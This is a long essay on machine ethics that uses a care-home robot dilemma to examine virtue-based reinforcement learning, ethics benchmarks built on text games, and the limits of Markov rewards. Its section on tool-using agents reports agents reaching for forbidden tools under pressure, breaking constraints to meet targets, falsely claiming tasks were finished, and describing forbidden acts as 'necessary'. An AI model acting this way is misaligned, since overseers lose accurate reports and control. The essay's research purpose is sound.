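| Tell the nurse without speaking to the resident | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Say nothing to anyone | 0 | 10 | 2 |
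| Press the resident until she takes the tablet | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask her why, and explain that the nurse has to know | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Many people would choose the last act. Under Stenseke's first proposal, in which the strongest virtue decides, the robot could never choose it, because it isn't the best act by any single virtue. If honesty is strongest, the robot goes straight to the nurse. If respect is strongest, it says nothing, and if care is strongest, it presses the resident. The losing virtues have no influence, so honesty at 0.51 against respect at 0.49 has the same effect as 0.9 against 0.1.

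The strengths also have to vary with the situation. If they are fixed, a robot with honesty at 0.6 and compassion at 0.5 puts honesty first whether the truth concerns a missed medicine or an ugly cardigan. The designer could multiply each strength by the importance of that virtue in the situation, but the robot would then have to estimate importance accurately, which is most of the original problem of deciding which virtue to act on.

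Stenseke's second proposal, a fixed priority among virtues, is easier to inspect, but it ignores how much better one act scores than another. If honesty comes first, an act that scores 7.01 on honesty beats one that scores 7.00, however unkind it is. Lower virtues can only break exact ties, which are rare when scores have decimals. A designer would soon want to add exceptions, such as letting care come first in an emergency, and would then need exceptions to those.

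Third, he proposes training the input network on scenes that people have labelled with the appropriate virtue. This could work well for scenes with one dominant virtue. In the tablet case, three careful labellers might agree that the robot should talk to the resident first, but label the scene "honesty", "respect" and "care". The network would then be trained on conflicting labels that don't record the action the labellers agreed on.

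Finally, Stenseke suggests hybrid virtues that combine different aspects of a situation. A hybrid of honesty, respect and care could learn to choose the fourth act. He doesn't specify how it would combine them, so it would have to learn the trade-offs from training data. If the act turned out badly, the learning system couldn't correct honesty or respect separately. Stenseke thought in 2021 that conflict between virtues was manageable, but the same paper lists technical solutions to it as future work. He fairly points out that rules and utilities can conflict too.

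A robot's role could supply the missing priorities. Stenseke describes a design for automated vehicles by Thornton and colleagues (2016) in which the vehicle's role determines how much weight it gives to rules and costs. For example, an ambulance carrying a patient in danger of dying may run a red light, but a taxi may not. This works when society has settled what a role permits. A care-home robot may be both the nurse's assistant and the resident's companion, and these roles can conflict because an assistant reports some things that a companion would keep private.

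### A separate score for every virtue

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives a designer a more precise way to handle such conflicts. At each step, the agent receives several rewards, perhaps one for each virtue, and the designer compares policies by their expected total for each reward. A policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every total and better on at least one. The designer can safely discard dominated policies if the scores are right. The remaining policies form the Pareto set.

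The Pareto set can be large. If the policies' scores on different virtues were unrelated, the chance that one of two randomly chosen policies dominates the other would be 1 in 2 with two virtues, but only 1 in 32 with six. Ghasemi and Crowley say that the choice of a policy from the Pareto set remains "fundamentally underdetermined", and a designer who has kept the virtues separate still has to make that choice.

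The usual method is to give each virtue a weight and add up the weighted scores. In the tablet example, equal weights would select the fourth act, with a total of 24 against 20 for the next best. But weighted sums can't select every policy in the Pareto set. Suppose three policies for answering residents' difficult questions have these scores on honesty and kindness:

- blunt: (10, 0)
- flattering: (0, 10)
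- tactful: (4, 4)

None of the three policies dominates another. Let honesty have weight w and kindness weight 1 − w. The blunt policy then scores 10w, the flattering one 10(1 − w) and the tactful one 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. Either w or 1 − w must be at least 0.5, so the blunt or the flattering policy always scores at least 5, and no choice of weights selects the tactful one.

Tact can be worth selecting even when a robot would get a better average score by flipping a coin between bluntness and flattery. The coin flip averages (5, 5), which beats tact's (4, 4) on both virtues, so a defender of weighted sums could argue against selecting tact here. But no single conversation scores (5, 5), because half the residents hear a cruel truth and the other half hear a comforting lie. Averaging might be acceptable for the number of minutes a robot spends on different tasks, which can even out over a week,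 but a resident who asks only once whether she is dying has no later answer to balance the first.

A designer who wants balance could judge each policy by whichever virtue scores lower, but has to decide whether to average across conversations before or after taking the lower score. If the robot takes the lower score in each conversation and then averages, the coin flip gets 0 and tact gets 4. If it averages first, the coin flip gets 5 and wins. Ghasemi and Crowley also suggest minimum thresholds for each virtue. A minimum of 3 in every conversation would leave only the tactful policy, while a minimum of 5 would leave none. The designer still needs a moral reason to choose one of these methods.

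### A weight large enough for ethics to win

The problem is simpler when one of the objectives is an ordinary task. *Fog of Love* (Vishwanath and Omlin, 2026) describes a simulation by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues in which an agent has to get from one place to another and can dispose of rubbish on the way. The agent received one reward for the journey and another for acting ethically, and learned to achieve both objectives.

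Their method, called an ethical embedding, combines the two rewards and gives the ethical one enough weight that the agent can get the highest total only by acting ethically. For example, suppose the agent earns 10 points for its journey if it walks past the rubbish, and 7 points plus 1 ethical point if it stops to clear it. With a weight of w on the ethical reward, clearing the rubbish scores 7 + w, so any weight above 3 makes it the better policy. The designer only needs to find a weight that is high enough, rather than guess how much ethics is worth relative to speed.

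The weight has to suit the environment. If a new shortcut raised the reward for ignoring the rubbish to 20, the weight would have to exceed 13. The method also assumes that the ethical reward is correct and that ethics should take priority over the task. Honesty and kindness are both ethical goals, so giving one of them an overwhelming weight would bring back the fixed ranking. Vishwanath and Omlin object that the approach is purely utilitarian, because it defines ethical goals through a second reward function.

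### Theories without a common scale

A designer may also be unsure which moral theory is correct. An agent could score an act under each theory and weight the scores by how likely each theory is to be true. But Ghasemi and Crowley, citing Ecoffet and Lehman's work on reinforcement learning under moral uncertainty among other sources, say that the theories typically lack a common cardinal scale. On a cardinal scale, the sizes of differences have meaning, as they do for lengths or temperatures. Without a common one, the combined reward depends on arbitrary choices about how to scale each theory's scores.

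Suppose a robot gives 60% probability to a theory based on duties, under which telling the nurse scores 1 and keeping quiet scores 0. It gives 40% to a theory based on welfare, under which telling scores 0 and keeping quiet scores 2. Telling gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and keeping quiet gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the robot keeps quiet. If the designer halves all the numbers in the welfare theory, its ranking of the acts stays the same, but keeping quiet now gets 0.4 and the robot tells the nurse.

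The designer might rescale each theory's scores so that its worst act gets 0 and its best gets 1. Telling then wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now suppose the robot could also forge the medicine record, which the duty theory scores at −9 and the welfare theory at 0. On the duty theory's new scale, forging gets 0, keeping quiet 0.9 and telling 1. Keeping quiet now gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94 against 0.6 for telling, so adding an act that the robot was never going to choose has reversed its decision. Letting the theories vote would avoid scales, but with only two theories the more probable one would win every vote, even when little is at stake according to that theory and a great deal according to the other.

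### Learning to stay close to a role model

Affinity-based reinforcement learning leaves the reward alone and adds a preference for certain ways of acting. The designer specifies a prior, which is a probability for each action that represents how a role model would behave. The agent then maximises

J = E[R] − λL

where E[R] is its expected reward, L is the average squared difference between its own action probabilities and the prior's, and λ (lambda) sets how much those differences cost. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* compares this to a delivery van in Manhattan that prefers right turns because they are safer. The van still reaches its destination, but not necessarily by the shortest route.

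The paper proposed the method for a simplified version of *Papers, Please*, a video game about an immigration officer. Vishwanath and Omlin later ran an experiment modelled on the game. The officer earns money for processing travellers correctly, loses it for mistakes, and must choose whether to spend its earnings on food or heating for its family. Some travellers offer bribes. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, a larger penalty brought the agent closer to its target for honest actions. Ghasemi and Crowley report that the method steered the agent towards the prior whether the probability of arrest was low or high.

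A small calculation shows why, and what the method leaves out. Suppose a bribe is worth 3, an arrest costs 10, and q is the probability of arrest, so taking a bribe gains 3 − 10q on average. If the prior refuses 95% of bribes and the agent refuses with probability p, it maximises

(1 − p)(3 − 10q) − λ(p − 0.95)²

The best choice is p = 0.95 − (3 − 10q)/2λ, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 10, the agent refuses 80% of bribes when it can't be caught, 90% when q = 0.2 and 95% when q = 0.3. It is more honest when someone may be watching, unlike the person who returns a lost wallet unseen. With λ = 100, it refuses 93.5% of bribes even when it can't be caught. A large λ makes the behaviour much more stable, but it also makes the agent follow the prior when the reward contains useful information that the prior lacks.

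At any value of λ, the agent treats each bribe as a separate draw with the same odds. An officer who took one bribe in 20 because his child was starving would be very different from one who took the same share at random, though both would match the prior. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* therefore suggests priors that depend on the state. For example, a sick relative might prompt the agent to consider bravery half the time, and a dying one more often. This is an improvement, but the designer must now specify which virtue each state calls for and how strongly.

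Vishwanath and Omlin compare the agent's balance between its prior and its reward to Aristotle's mean. The comparison is weak in this case because Aristotle's mean lies between two vices, while this agent balances a role model's honesty against the profit from bribes. An officer halfway between those two would still be corrupt.

Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that the experiment had a single agent, that the designers fixed the probability of arrest from outside, and that the results were sensitive to the choice of λ and prior. Vishwanath and Omlin add that it resolved only one dilemma and had few possible actions.

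### Six virtues in a board game

Vishwanath and Omlin's newer experiment involves more conflict. It adapts Fog of Love, a board game in which two players are in a relationship. Each agent has targets for some of six traits (discipline, sincerity, sensitivity, extraversion, gentleness and curiosity) and can't see the other's targets. Both must also reach a satisfaction score of 30. In each of 100 scenes, the agents simultaneously choose one of three options, which change their traits and satisfaction by stated amounts. Matching choices usually raise satisfaction and different choices lower it, so an agent may have to sacrifice its own targets for the relationship.

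Agents trained with a standard method reached 39% of their goals. Vishwanath and Omlin then gave each agent an affinity for one trait. Whenever the agent's score for that trait fell short of its target, a short program looked for the first option that would help, and the prior favoured that option. These agents reached 58% to 63% of all their goals, and 98% or 99% of those for the favoured trait.

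Other results in the paper make it hard to credit this improvement to virtue. Agents with a prior that favoured all three options equally reached 57% of their goals, nearly as many as the agents with a favoured trait. When both agents preferred option 1, whatever it contained, they reached 68%, because their choices often matched and they gained satisfaction. Much of the overall gain in success rate may therefore come from discouraging extreme policies or helping the agents to coordinate. The near-perfect scores on favoured traits are better evidence that the method can steer an agent towards a particular trait, but Vishwanath and Omlin don't report how often agents that didn't favour those traits reached the same targets.

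Vishwanath and Omlin also gave one agent affinities for all six traits and the other none. The agent with affinities reached 98% of the favoured targets as the first player and 86% as the second. They suggest that the second player's affinities conflicted, since one option can help one trait and harm another. But the conflicts should have been similar in both cases, so something else may explain at least part of the difference. Each figure is also an average of only seven trials.

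The game also leaves out the question of what a virtue requires. Each option carries labels such as "gentleness +1", and an agent's target may be negative. In one of the paper's examples, a player must reach a gentleness of −3, so it succeeds by being harsh. Vishwanath and Omlin defend treating these numbers as virtues by citing MacIntyre's view that practices have their own virtues, such as strategic imagination in chess. That may justify calling curiosity a virtue in a game about relationships, but it is a poor reason to call an agent virtuous for reaching a randomly assigned level of harshness.

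### A router above the virtues

Ghasemi and Crowley propose a layered design that combines several methods. A "deontic guard" first removes every act that breaks a non-negotiable rule. A "context router" then chooses between a virtue policy, which keeps the agent's character consistent, and a utilitarian policy, which aims for the best outcome. The design also includes a safe fallback. In the tablet case, the guard might rule out hiding the medicine in the resident's food. The router might choose the virtue policy on an ordinary evening and the utilitarian one if missing the dose could cause a stroke within hours. If neither policy seemed suitable, the fallback could be to call the nurse.

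The guard is the most developed part of the idea. Engineers can write some constraints in formal logic and use model checking to verify that a policy obeys them in every state of a model. This check protects the resident only if the model correctly describes which acts count as hiding her medicine. The router is more speculative. Ghasemi and Crowley hypothesise that an agent could learn when to switch by interacting with others and valuing its reputation among them, which might also keep its dispositions stable when its partners or incentives change. In a home where busy staff like residents to swallow their tablets quickly, a robot that values its reputation with staff could learn to pressure residents.

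They call the design a conceptual framework and report no experiments with it. They also ask whether a system can switch effectively between the two policies. The router has to recognise which situations call for consistent character and which for attention to outcomes, so its task is much like that of the input network that sorts situations by virtue. But the router chooses between only two policies, and the guard limits the damage if it chooses the wrong one.

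Ghasemi and Crowley end by asking whether an agent must eventually combine all its ethical guidance into a single number. They suggest that, if it must, the cause may be a structural limitation of standard reinforcement learning.

The reduction is harmless in one respect, because any agent that settles on a policy acts as if it had given that policy the highest score. Rewarding the agent step by step is more restrictive. Suppose a robot has two conversations, each of which can be either honest or kind, and its designer prefers one of each to two of the same. If an honest conversation earns reward a and a kind one earns reward b, the designer needs a + b to be greater than both 2a and 2b. That would require b to be greater than a and a to be greater than b, which is impossible.

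The designer can avoid this problem by including the first conversation in the robot's state, so that the reward for the second depends on what the robot has already done. One number per step is then enough if the state contains the right history and someone has decided how much to reward balance. But a robot that receives only that number can't tell from a low reward whether it was dishonest or unkind.

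## How an action gets its moral description

The example of a robot with two conversations, each either honest or kind, assumed that somebody could tell which was which. Simulations such as BridgeWorld give the agent actions already labelled "lie" or "help". A real care-home robot turns its wheels, closes its gripper and produces strings of words, none of which has a moral label. Before it can follow an honesty rule or learn from blame for dishonesty, it has to know which of these outputs would be dishonest in its situation.

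### One sentence, several acts

In an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man operates a pump by moving his arms up and down, which sends poisoned water to a house and poisons the people who live there. Anscombe counts this as a single action with several descriptions, and thinks an action can be intentional under one description but not another. If somebody asks the man why he is pumping water and he sincerely replies that he didn't know he was, he isn't pumping water intentionally, though he may still be moving his arms intentionally.

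Donald Davidson held a similar view. In his example, someone flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Davidson takes this to be one action that is intentional when described as flipping the switch or turning on the light, but not when described as alerting the burglar.

The robot's report about the pocketed tablet works the same way. Suppose the robot promised the nurse at the start of the shift to report missed doses. Later the resident explained why she was refusing her tablet, and the robot agreed to keep it between them. Now it tells the nurse, "She didn't take her tablet." With this one sentence the robot informs the nurse, keeps its promise to her and betrays the resident's confidence. If a neighbour can hear, it also reveals the resident's medical affairs to him, perhaps without knowing he is there.

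Alvin Goldman would count several acts here. He holds that two acts are the same only if they have all the same properties, so pumping water and poisoning people are different acts. Critics object that a man who pumps water at noon while smiling would then be doing three pumpings. Anscombe's view that the man performs only one act also has an odd consequence. He moved his hands before he poisoned anyone, so the act would have happened before itself. An engineer can often leave this dispute open, since on both views the man's movements alone don't determine what he did. The dispute matters more when a program counts offences, because uttering one sentence might count as one offence or several.

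### What fixes the description

Whether the robot is informing, betraying or deceiving someone depends on at least five things besides its words, and a log of its behaviour records some of them better than others.

| What fixes the description | How it changes "She didn't take her tablet" | What a log can record |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | If the robot thinks she swallowed it, it is trying to deceive the nurse, even if the sentence is true | A stored probability, if the robot keeps one |
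| Intention | The robot may be protecting her health or seeking the nurse's approval | A written plan, which may not be what produced the sentence |
| Convention | If staff use "didn't take" for any late dose, the sentence reports a delay | The words, but not how staff understand them |
| Consent | If she agreed that the nurse could know, the robot is passing on a message | Her words, but not whether she felt pressured |
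| Role | Said to the nurse it is a report, and said to another resident it is gossip | Who was present, and their jobs if the staff list is correct |

Aristotle's distinction between making and acting helps explain why logs capture some descriptions of an action better than others. A repair succeeds if the fridge works afterwards, even if the repairer was lucky, so a sensor can check it. Acting justly or keeping a promise has no product separate from the act itself. No sensor can confirm that the robot respected the person it handed a tablet to, although its gripper can confirm the delivery.

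Intention is especially hard to recover, and a designer can't safely equate it with the effects a robot predicts with high probability. In Davidson's example, a man presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies at once. He isn't at all confident that he is succeeding, but Davidson thinks that if he is, he is doing it intentionally. Some philosophers dispute the example, but a robot could surely try to mislead a nurse while expecting to fail. It could also be certain that its report will embarrass the resident without aiming to embarrass her.

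Another test asks what the agent would have done if the facts had been different. In an example from Löhrer and Sehon, Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it weren't delicious, but not if it weren't healthy, then she ate it for her health. An engineer can rerun a robot's decision, though not a person's, by restoring the robot's saved state and changing one fact. Suppose the robot still reports a missed dose when the nurse has no way to praise it, but says nothing when the missed tablet is a harmless sweet. This would be good evidence that it reports for the sake of the resident's health. The test is less useful if the robot's behaviour varies from run to run, or if changing one fact makes the whole situation unfamiliar to it.

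### When the robot does nothing

Many moral descriptions depend on whether an agent did harm or merely allowed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that if the difference has no moral importance, there should be no objection to active euthanasia wherever passive euthanasia is permissible. Consequentialists believe that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and nearly all their opponents disagree.

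An agent can do harm without sending a command and can allow harm by sending one, so checking whether a command was sent does not reliably distinguish the two. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in the next second without any new command. If it hits a pedestrian, it has run her over, and nobody would say that it merely allowed her to be hurt. A robot holding up a resident who has fainted has to send a command to open its gripper, but if she then falls, many people would say that the robot let her fall.

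Decision models often include a single action called "wait" or "do nothing". A robot that waits may be keeping the resident's secret, withholding information from the nurse and leaving a wet floor that somebody could slip on. There are countless other things it isn't doing, but philosophers often use "omission" only for things the agent was in some sense supposed to do. The robot's omissions therefore depend on its duties, which it can't detect with its camera.

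One "wait" action can still be enough if its reward depends on the state. Waiting could earn 0 while a resident sleeps and −100 while she chokes. But the state then has to include every duty the robot has at that moment. Blame is also hard to interpret. If the nurse criticises the robot the next morning, its record for five past eight contains only "wait", so the robot cannot tell which of the three omissions she minded. BridgeWorld avoids this problem because the only thing an agent can ignore there is a specific request.

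A designer could have the robot record each duty it considers and decides against, but the record would omit duties it never considered. Carolina Sartorio makes a similar point about people. When someone doesn't help a friend move, the best explanation may be that they never formed an intention to help, rather than that they decided not to.

### Labelling the source code of games

Text adventure games gave researchers an early way to study moral descriptions in worlds more complicated than BridgeWorld. The player types commands such as "take lamp", and the game responds in prose. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues labelled 25 games from the publisher Infocom. Students who had learned the games' programming language spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking the lines where something morally significant happens. The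 modified games output the label whenever a marked event occurs.

Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person scores 3, theft 2 and lying 1. If the agent shows that it intends an act but the act doesn't happen, the score falls by one, to a minimum of 1, so attempted theft scores 1. The students labelled an act bad if it had a bad aspect, even if something else might outweigh it. Under this rule they didn't have to judge the act overall, and a lie told to save a life is still labelled as a lie.

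Two annotators independently labelled 42 scenes. They agreed on the broad category every time and on the degree 95% of the time. But somebody had already picked out the scenes, so these figures don't show whether two people reading the same code would mark the same lines. Omissions are a particular problem for this method because an agent that walks past an injured man may not trigger any line of code that a student could have marked.

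The scoring also brings back the dispute about counting acts. One act can receive several labels, and the program adds up their scores. If annotators labelled the taking of a diary as both theft (2) and invasion of privacy (1), it would score 3, the same as killing someone.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that the games often reward bad behaviour. When human experts played to win, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. The researchers then trained agents to play, and steered some of them with a language model that in effect banned any action it rated immoral. Steering reduced the average immorality score by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, although the figure in the paper's text is 64%. Steering hardly changed the agents' progress, but they earned less than 4% of the available score with or without it.

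The language model's input was only the word "I" followed by the command, as in "I take the lamp," which didn't show whether the lamp belonged to the player. When the researchers steered the agents with the students' labels instead, the immorality score fell to 0.13 and the agents made nearly as much progress. Correct descriptions therefore worked far better than the model's predictions, although a stronger model might have made better predictions from the same few words.

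### Points and harm in MACHIAVELLI

MACHIAVELLI, a larger collection that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. Players choose actions from a list instead of inventing commands. The labels cover 13 kinds of ethical violation, along with measures of power-seeking and harm to other characters' well-being. The definition of deception includes white lies and lying by omission, so unlike a list of forbidden commands, it can apply to a player who keeps quiet. But the definition of physical harm doesn't include intention, so an accidental injury and a deliberate one can receive the same label.

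Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this collection in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* to compare ways of steering an agent. They scored behaviour against labels that combined the judgments of several experts. When training their own classifiers, they discarded scenes on which crowdworkers disagreed. Discarding these scenes makes the training labels more reliable but removes many of the acts that people find hard to describe.

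The table shows their results on ten games. It gives violations as a percentage of the number that an agent choosing at random commits.

| Agent | Share of available points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 12.0% | 100 |
| Trained only for points | 29.7% | 162 |
| Trained with a penalty for acts a classifier judged harmful | 27.7% | 106 |
| Trained for points, then steered equally by reward and a classifier | 15.6% | 100 |
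| Chooses by the classifier alone | 11.9% | 95 |

The agent trained only for points earned about two and a half times as many as the random one and committed 62% more violations. Adding a penalty during training, as Pan and colleagues had done, removed most of the extra violations and lowered the score by only two percentage points. Steering the finished agent with a classifier needed no retraining and let Mujtaba and colleagues choose which kind of violation to reduce, but it lowered the score by nearly half. The trade-off also depends on the games' plots, since some scenes can't continue without a violation.

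Steering agents away from one kind of act could lead them to another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offered deception as a milder alternative to killing. A designer who counted only killings would miss this.

### Agents that use tools

Newer agents act by calling software tools, for example to send an email or change a database. A tool's name describes what it does, sometimes misleadingly. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested agents that could complete a task with either an acceptable tool or one they should have avoided, while messages from simulated managers put them under increasing pressure. As the pressure increased, the agents made fewer attempts with the acceptable tool. The forbidden tools had harmful-sounding names in some runs and harmless-sounding names in others. An agent that avoids a tool only when its name sounds harmful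 is responding to the name and may not have worked out what the tool would do.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) contrasts its tests with those in MACHIAVELLI, where the games are fictional and achievements measurably conflict with ethics. Its agents get an ordinary task and a performance target, with no instruction to do anything wrong. The tests check whether they will break an ethical, legal or safety constraint to reach the target. This setup is closer to the care home, where a robot with a target for doses taken might learn to record a tablet as swallowed as soon as it hands the tablet over.

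An agent may also describe its own actions wrongly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such systems, discusses a study by Shapira and colleagues in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that could use email, a chat service and a computer's command line. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the system's state showed that it hadn't. The system's records don't show whether the agent was lying or mistaken, because that depends on what it believed.

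Some agents justify an action by describing it in more favourable terms. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) includes a scoring guide that checks agents' reasoning for arguments that high stakes make a forbidden act "ethical" or "necessary". A care-home robot could similarly describe crushing a tablet into a resident's yoghurt as "supporting her treatment". If the robot's training relied on its own account of its actions, it could earn rewards by making the account sound better without changing its behaviour.

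An agent that is unsure how to describe an act can ask a person. *GAIN* (2026) tested how language models weigh norms against business goals, and found that GPT models tended to refer ambiguous situations to someone else, while Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 were more willing to depart from the norm. Asking helps if the agent recognises that the case is ambiguous. It may also be an act with its own moral description, since a robot would probably reveal the resident's secret by asking the nurse for permission to share it.

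### Learning descriptions from context

A designer could reply that an agent doesn't need a definition of deception if it can learn from labelled examples in context. Mujtaba and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Their classifiers read the scene as well as the proposed action, and were tested on games that weren't in their training data. On average they found about 90% of the acts with a given label, and 89% of their judgments were correct.

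But labelled acts are rare, so most of the flags are false, as with the care-home robot's alarms earlier. Calculations from the classifiers' published scores show that only about 29% of the choices they flagged as deception carried that label, compared with 11% for killing and about 1% for unfairness. Mujtaba and colleagues accept false alarms in order to miss fewer violations, which is reasonable in a game. But if most of the sentences a care-home robot flagged as lies were honest, it would often keep quiet when the nurse needed to know something.

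The classifiers also did worst on unfairness in other respects. They found only 67% of unfair acts, compared with 96% of acts causing physical harm. This may be because they had few examples of unfairness to learn from, or because unfairness depends more on what people are owed, which a description of the scene may not mention.

Larger models can probably do much better than these small classifiers, but every classifier depends on what its context contains. A game's prose often states who owns the lamp and what the hero is planning. The robot in the care home has no narration to supply facts such as what it promised a resident last week.

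### Settling descriptions in advance

The other reply is to use the agent only where people have already agreed on what its actions count as. Thornton and colleagues' use of role morality for automated vehicles, described earlier, depends on that agreement. Traffic law defines running a red light mostly by where the vehicle is and what colour the light is, so the car can detect the act without information about anyone's intentions. The car's role as an ambulance or a taxi then helps determine whether the act is permissible.

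Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, modelled a pedestrian crossing as a POMDP. The car keeps an estimate of whether a pedestrian is crossing and uses it to choose how hard to accelerate or brake. Thornton tested the speed control on a real vehicle on a closed course. The car outputs only an acceleration, but this is usually enough, together with the positions of the car and the pedestrian, to tell whether the car gave way.

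Traffic law doesn't settle how to describe every action. A car that stops at a crossing and then creeps forward may comply with the law while bullying the pedestrian into hurrying. Whether it has bullied her depends partly on how she understands the movement, and drivers and pedestrians in different cities may understand it differently. Even if the designer restricts the car to a few streets, people there will still interpret its behaviour in ways the law doesn't mention.

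A care home could settle some descriptions by rule, as traffic law does. Its medicine chart might have separate entries for "offered", "seen to swallow" and "refused", and the robot might be allowed to enter "refused" only if the resident has said no twice. This would stop the robot from recording a tablet as taken when it had only handed the tablet over. The chart wouldn't settle whether telling the nurse is a betrayal, because that depends on what the resident and the robot have said to each other.

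The home could deal with this by telling every resident on arrival that the robot reports all missed doses, and never letting the robot promise otherwise. Its sentence to the nurse would then be a report that the resident had good reason to expect. But a resident who wants to keep a refusal private may learn to pocket her tablet when the robot can't see her.

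## Whether the moral value of outcomes can be written as a reward

Suppose a care home has told its residents that its robot reports all missed doses, and the robot tells the nurse that a resident refused her blood pressure tablet. Everyone agrees that the report was honest. To learn from it, the robot still has to find out what the report caused, and it needs a number for how good that was. Either step can fail on its own. The robot might identify the outcome correctly but have a reward that only counts tablets swallowed, or it might have a well-designed reward but misread the outcome.

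### Finding out what an action brought about

Many effects are delayed. The nurse might pass the refusal on to a doctor, who changes the medicine, and three weeks later the resident is no longer dizzy. An outcome network that classifies the scene just after the report would detect only that she is annoyed. If the robot makes one decision a minute, the improvement comes 30,240 steps after the report. At γ = 0.9999, a reward that far away counts for about 5% of its value, and at γ = 0.99 it counts for almost nothing. Waiting three weeks to classify the outcome would also make its cause harder to identify, since meals, visitors or other people's decisions in that time might have cured the dizziness.

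Side effects are easy to leave out of a reward. A neighbour who overhears the robot's report may start hiding his own tablets, but a designer listing the report's possible results would probably not think of him. The robot could compare what happened with what would have happened if it had said nothing, and treat every difference as an effect. But it would have to estimate what would have happened, and someone would still have to say which differences were good.

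Comparisons of this kind also give odd results when several causes combine. Suppose a resident falls after the robot failed to report her dizziness and the nurse failed to read her notes, and the designer scores the fall as a harm of 10. If either precaution alone would have prevented the fall, each failure made a difference of 10, and the two shares add up to 20. If both were needed, correcting one failure would have changed nothing, so each share is 0. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the difference a cause makes over every order in which the causes could be added. It gives each failure a share of 5 in both cases. But calculating it requires the result of every combination of causes, and an even split may be unfair if reporting dizziness was the robot's job.

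### When the best plan takes too long to find

An agent that chooses by consequences also has to predict them. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, calculated how much computation this takes. He began with the very generous assumption that the agent has an "oracle", an imaginary device that returns the moral value of any action or plan in a single step. The agent only has to query the oracle about each possibility and pick the best.

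An agent that must choose one of n possible actions has n options to evaluate. If it can combine any number of different actions, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible plans, and more if order matters, as when a medicine works only if taken before food.

| Possible actions | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion |

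At a billion questions a second, working through the last figure would take about 210 years. A best plan exists in every case, and checking every plan would find it, but the agent can't finish checking in time to act.

Real agents have no oracle and must work out the consequences themselves. One standard tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which events directly affect the probabilities of others. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating them. This means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Finding the most probable explanation of what has already happened is also NP-hard in general.

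Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. His results rule out a machine that always finds the best plan quickly, whatever the situation. They are a much weaker objection to a care-home robot with four possible actions about a tablet, since, as he points out, intractability matters little when the input is sure to stay small. The problem is also easier when each event affects only the next, because the work then grows in proportion to the length of the chain. The number of plans to compare grows so fast in other cases because the value of a combination may be unrelated to the values of its parts. If most of the robot's actions don't interfere with each other, it can consider them separately. But it can't tell in advance that two actions won't interfere, and if its model leaves out a connection to save time, its predictions may be wrong.

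### Equal treatment as a counterexample

Suppose the robot recognises outcomes perfectly and we only need to write down their value. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In standard reinforcement learning, that number is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action and, in some versions, the next state.

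A simple rule of fairness shows the limit. Two residents ask the robot, one after the other, whether their visitors may stay late. Treatment a is to let them stay another hour, and treatment b is to have them leave at the usual time. The home accepts either treatment as long as both residents get the same one. Write r₁(a) for the reward for giving the first resident treatment a, and so on, and let γ discount the second decision. The four policies have these values:

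- V(aa) = r₁(a) + γr₂(a)
- V(bb) = r₁(b) + γr₂(b)
- V(ab) = r₁(a) + γr₂(b)
- V(ba) = r₁(b) + γr₂(a)

The returns of the two permitted policies, aa and bb, sum to r₁(a) + r₁(b) + γr₂(a) + γr₂(b), and so do the returns of the two forbidden policies, ab and ba. No choice of rewards can make each permitted policy better than each forbidden one, because the permitted sum would then have to be larger. If the designer makes both permitted policies optimal, both forbidden ones become optimal too.

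The earlier example of two conversations, one that should be honest and one that should be kind, failed for a similar reason, but the reward for honesty was the same in both. Here the designer can set a different reward for each resident, but this doesn't help.

The proof assumes that the second request comes at the same time whatever the robot did about the first, that the state at that point doesn't record the first decision, and that the robot judges policies by their expected return from the start. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use the opposite case, where an agent must act differently in two states. They show that changing the discount, or the probabilities of moving between the states, doesn't make a suitable reward possible.

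If the robot needed only one good policy, a reward of 1 each time visitors stay would be enough, because it makes aa the best policy and aa is fair. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that for any policy that picks a definite action in each state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. But they point out that training often stops short of the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too. With the reward above, and ignoring the discount, aa scores 2, ab and ba score 1, and bb scores 0. A robot that starts by refusing both residents can therefore improve its score by favouring one of them, and it will have learned an unfair policy if training ends there.

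### How far the limits extend

Abel and colleagues also showed how to check whether a given task has a Markov reward. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy is expected to visit that state and take that action, with later visits discounted. Requiring one policy to have a higher value than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the rewards, and linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that there are none. The researchers tested randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies in small random worlds, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that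 works in both.

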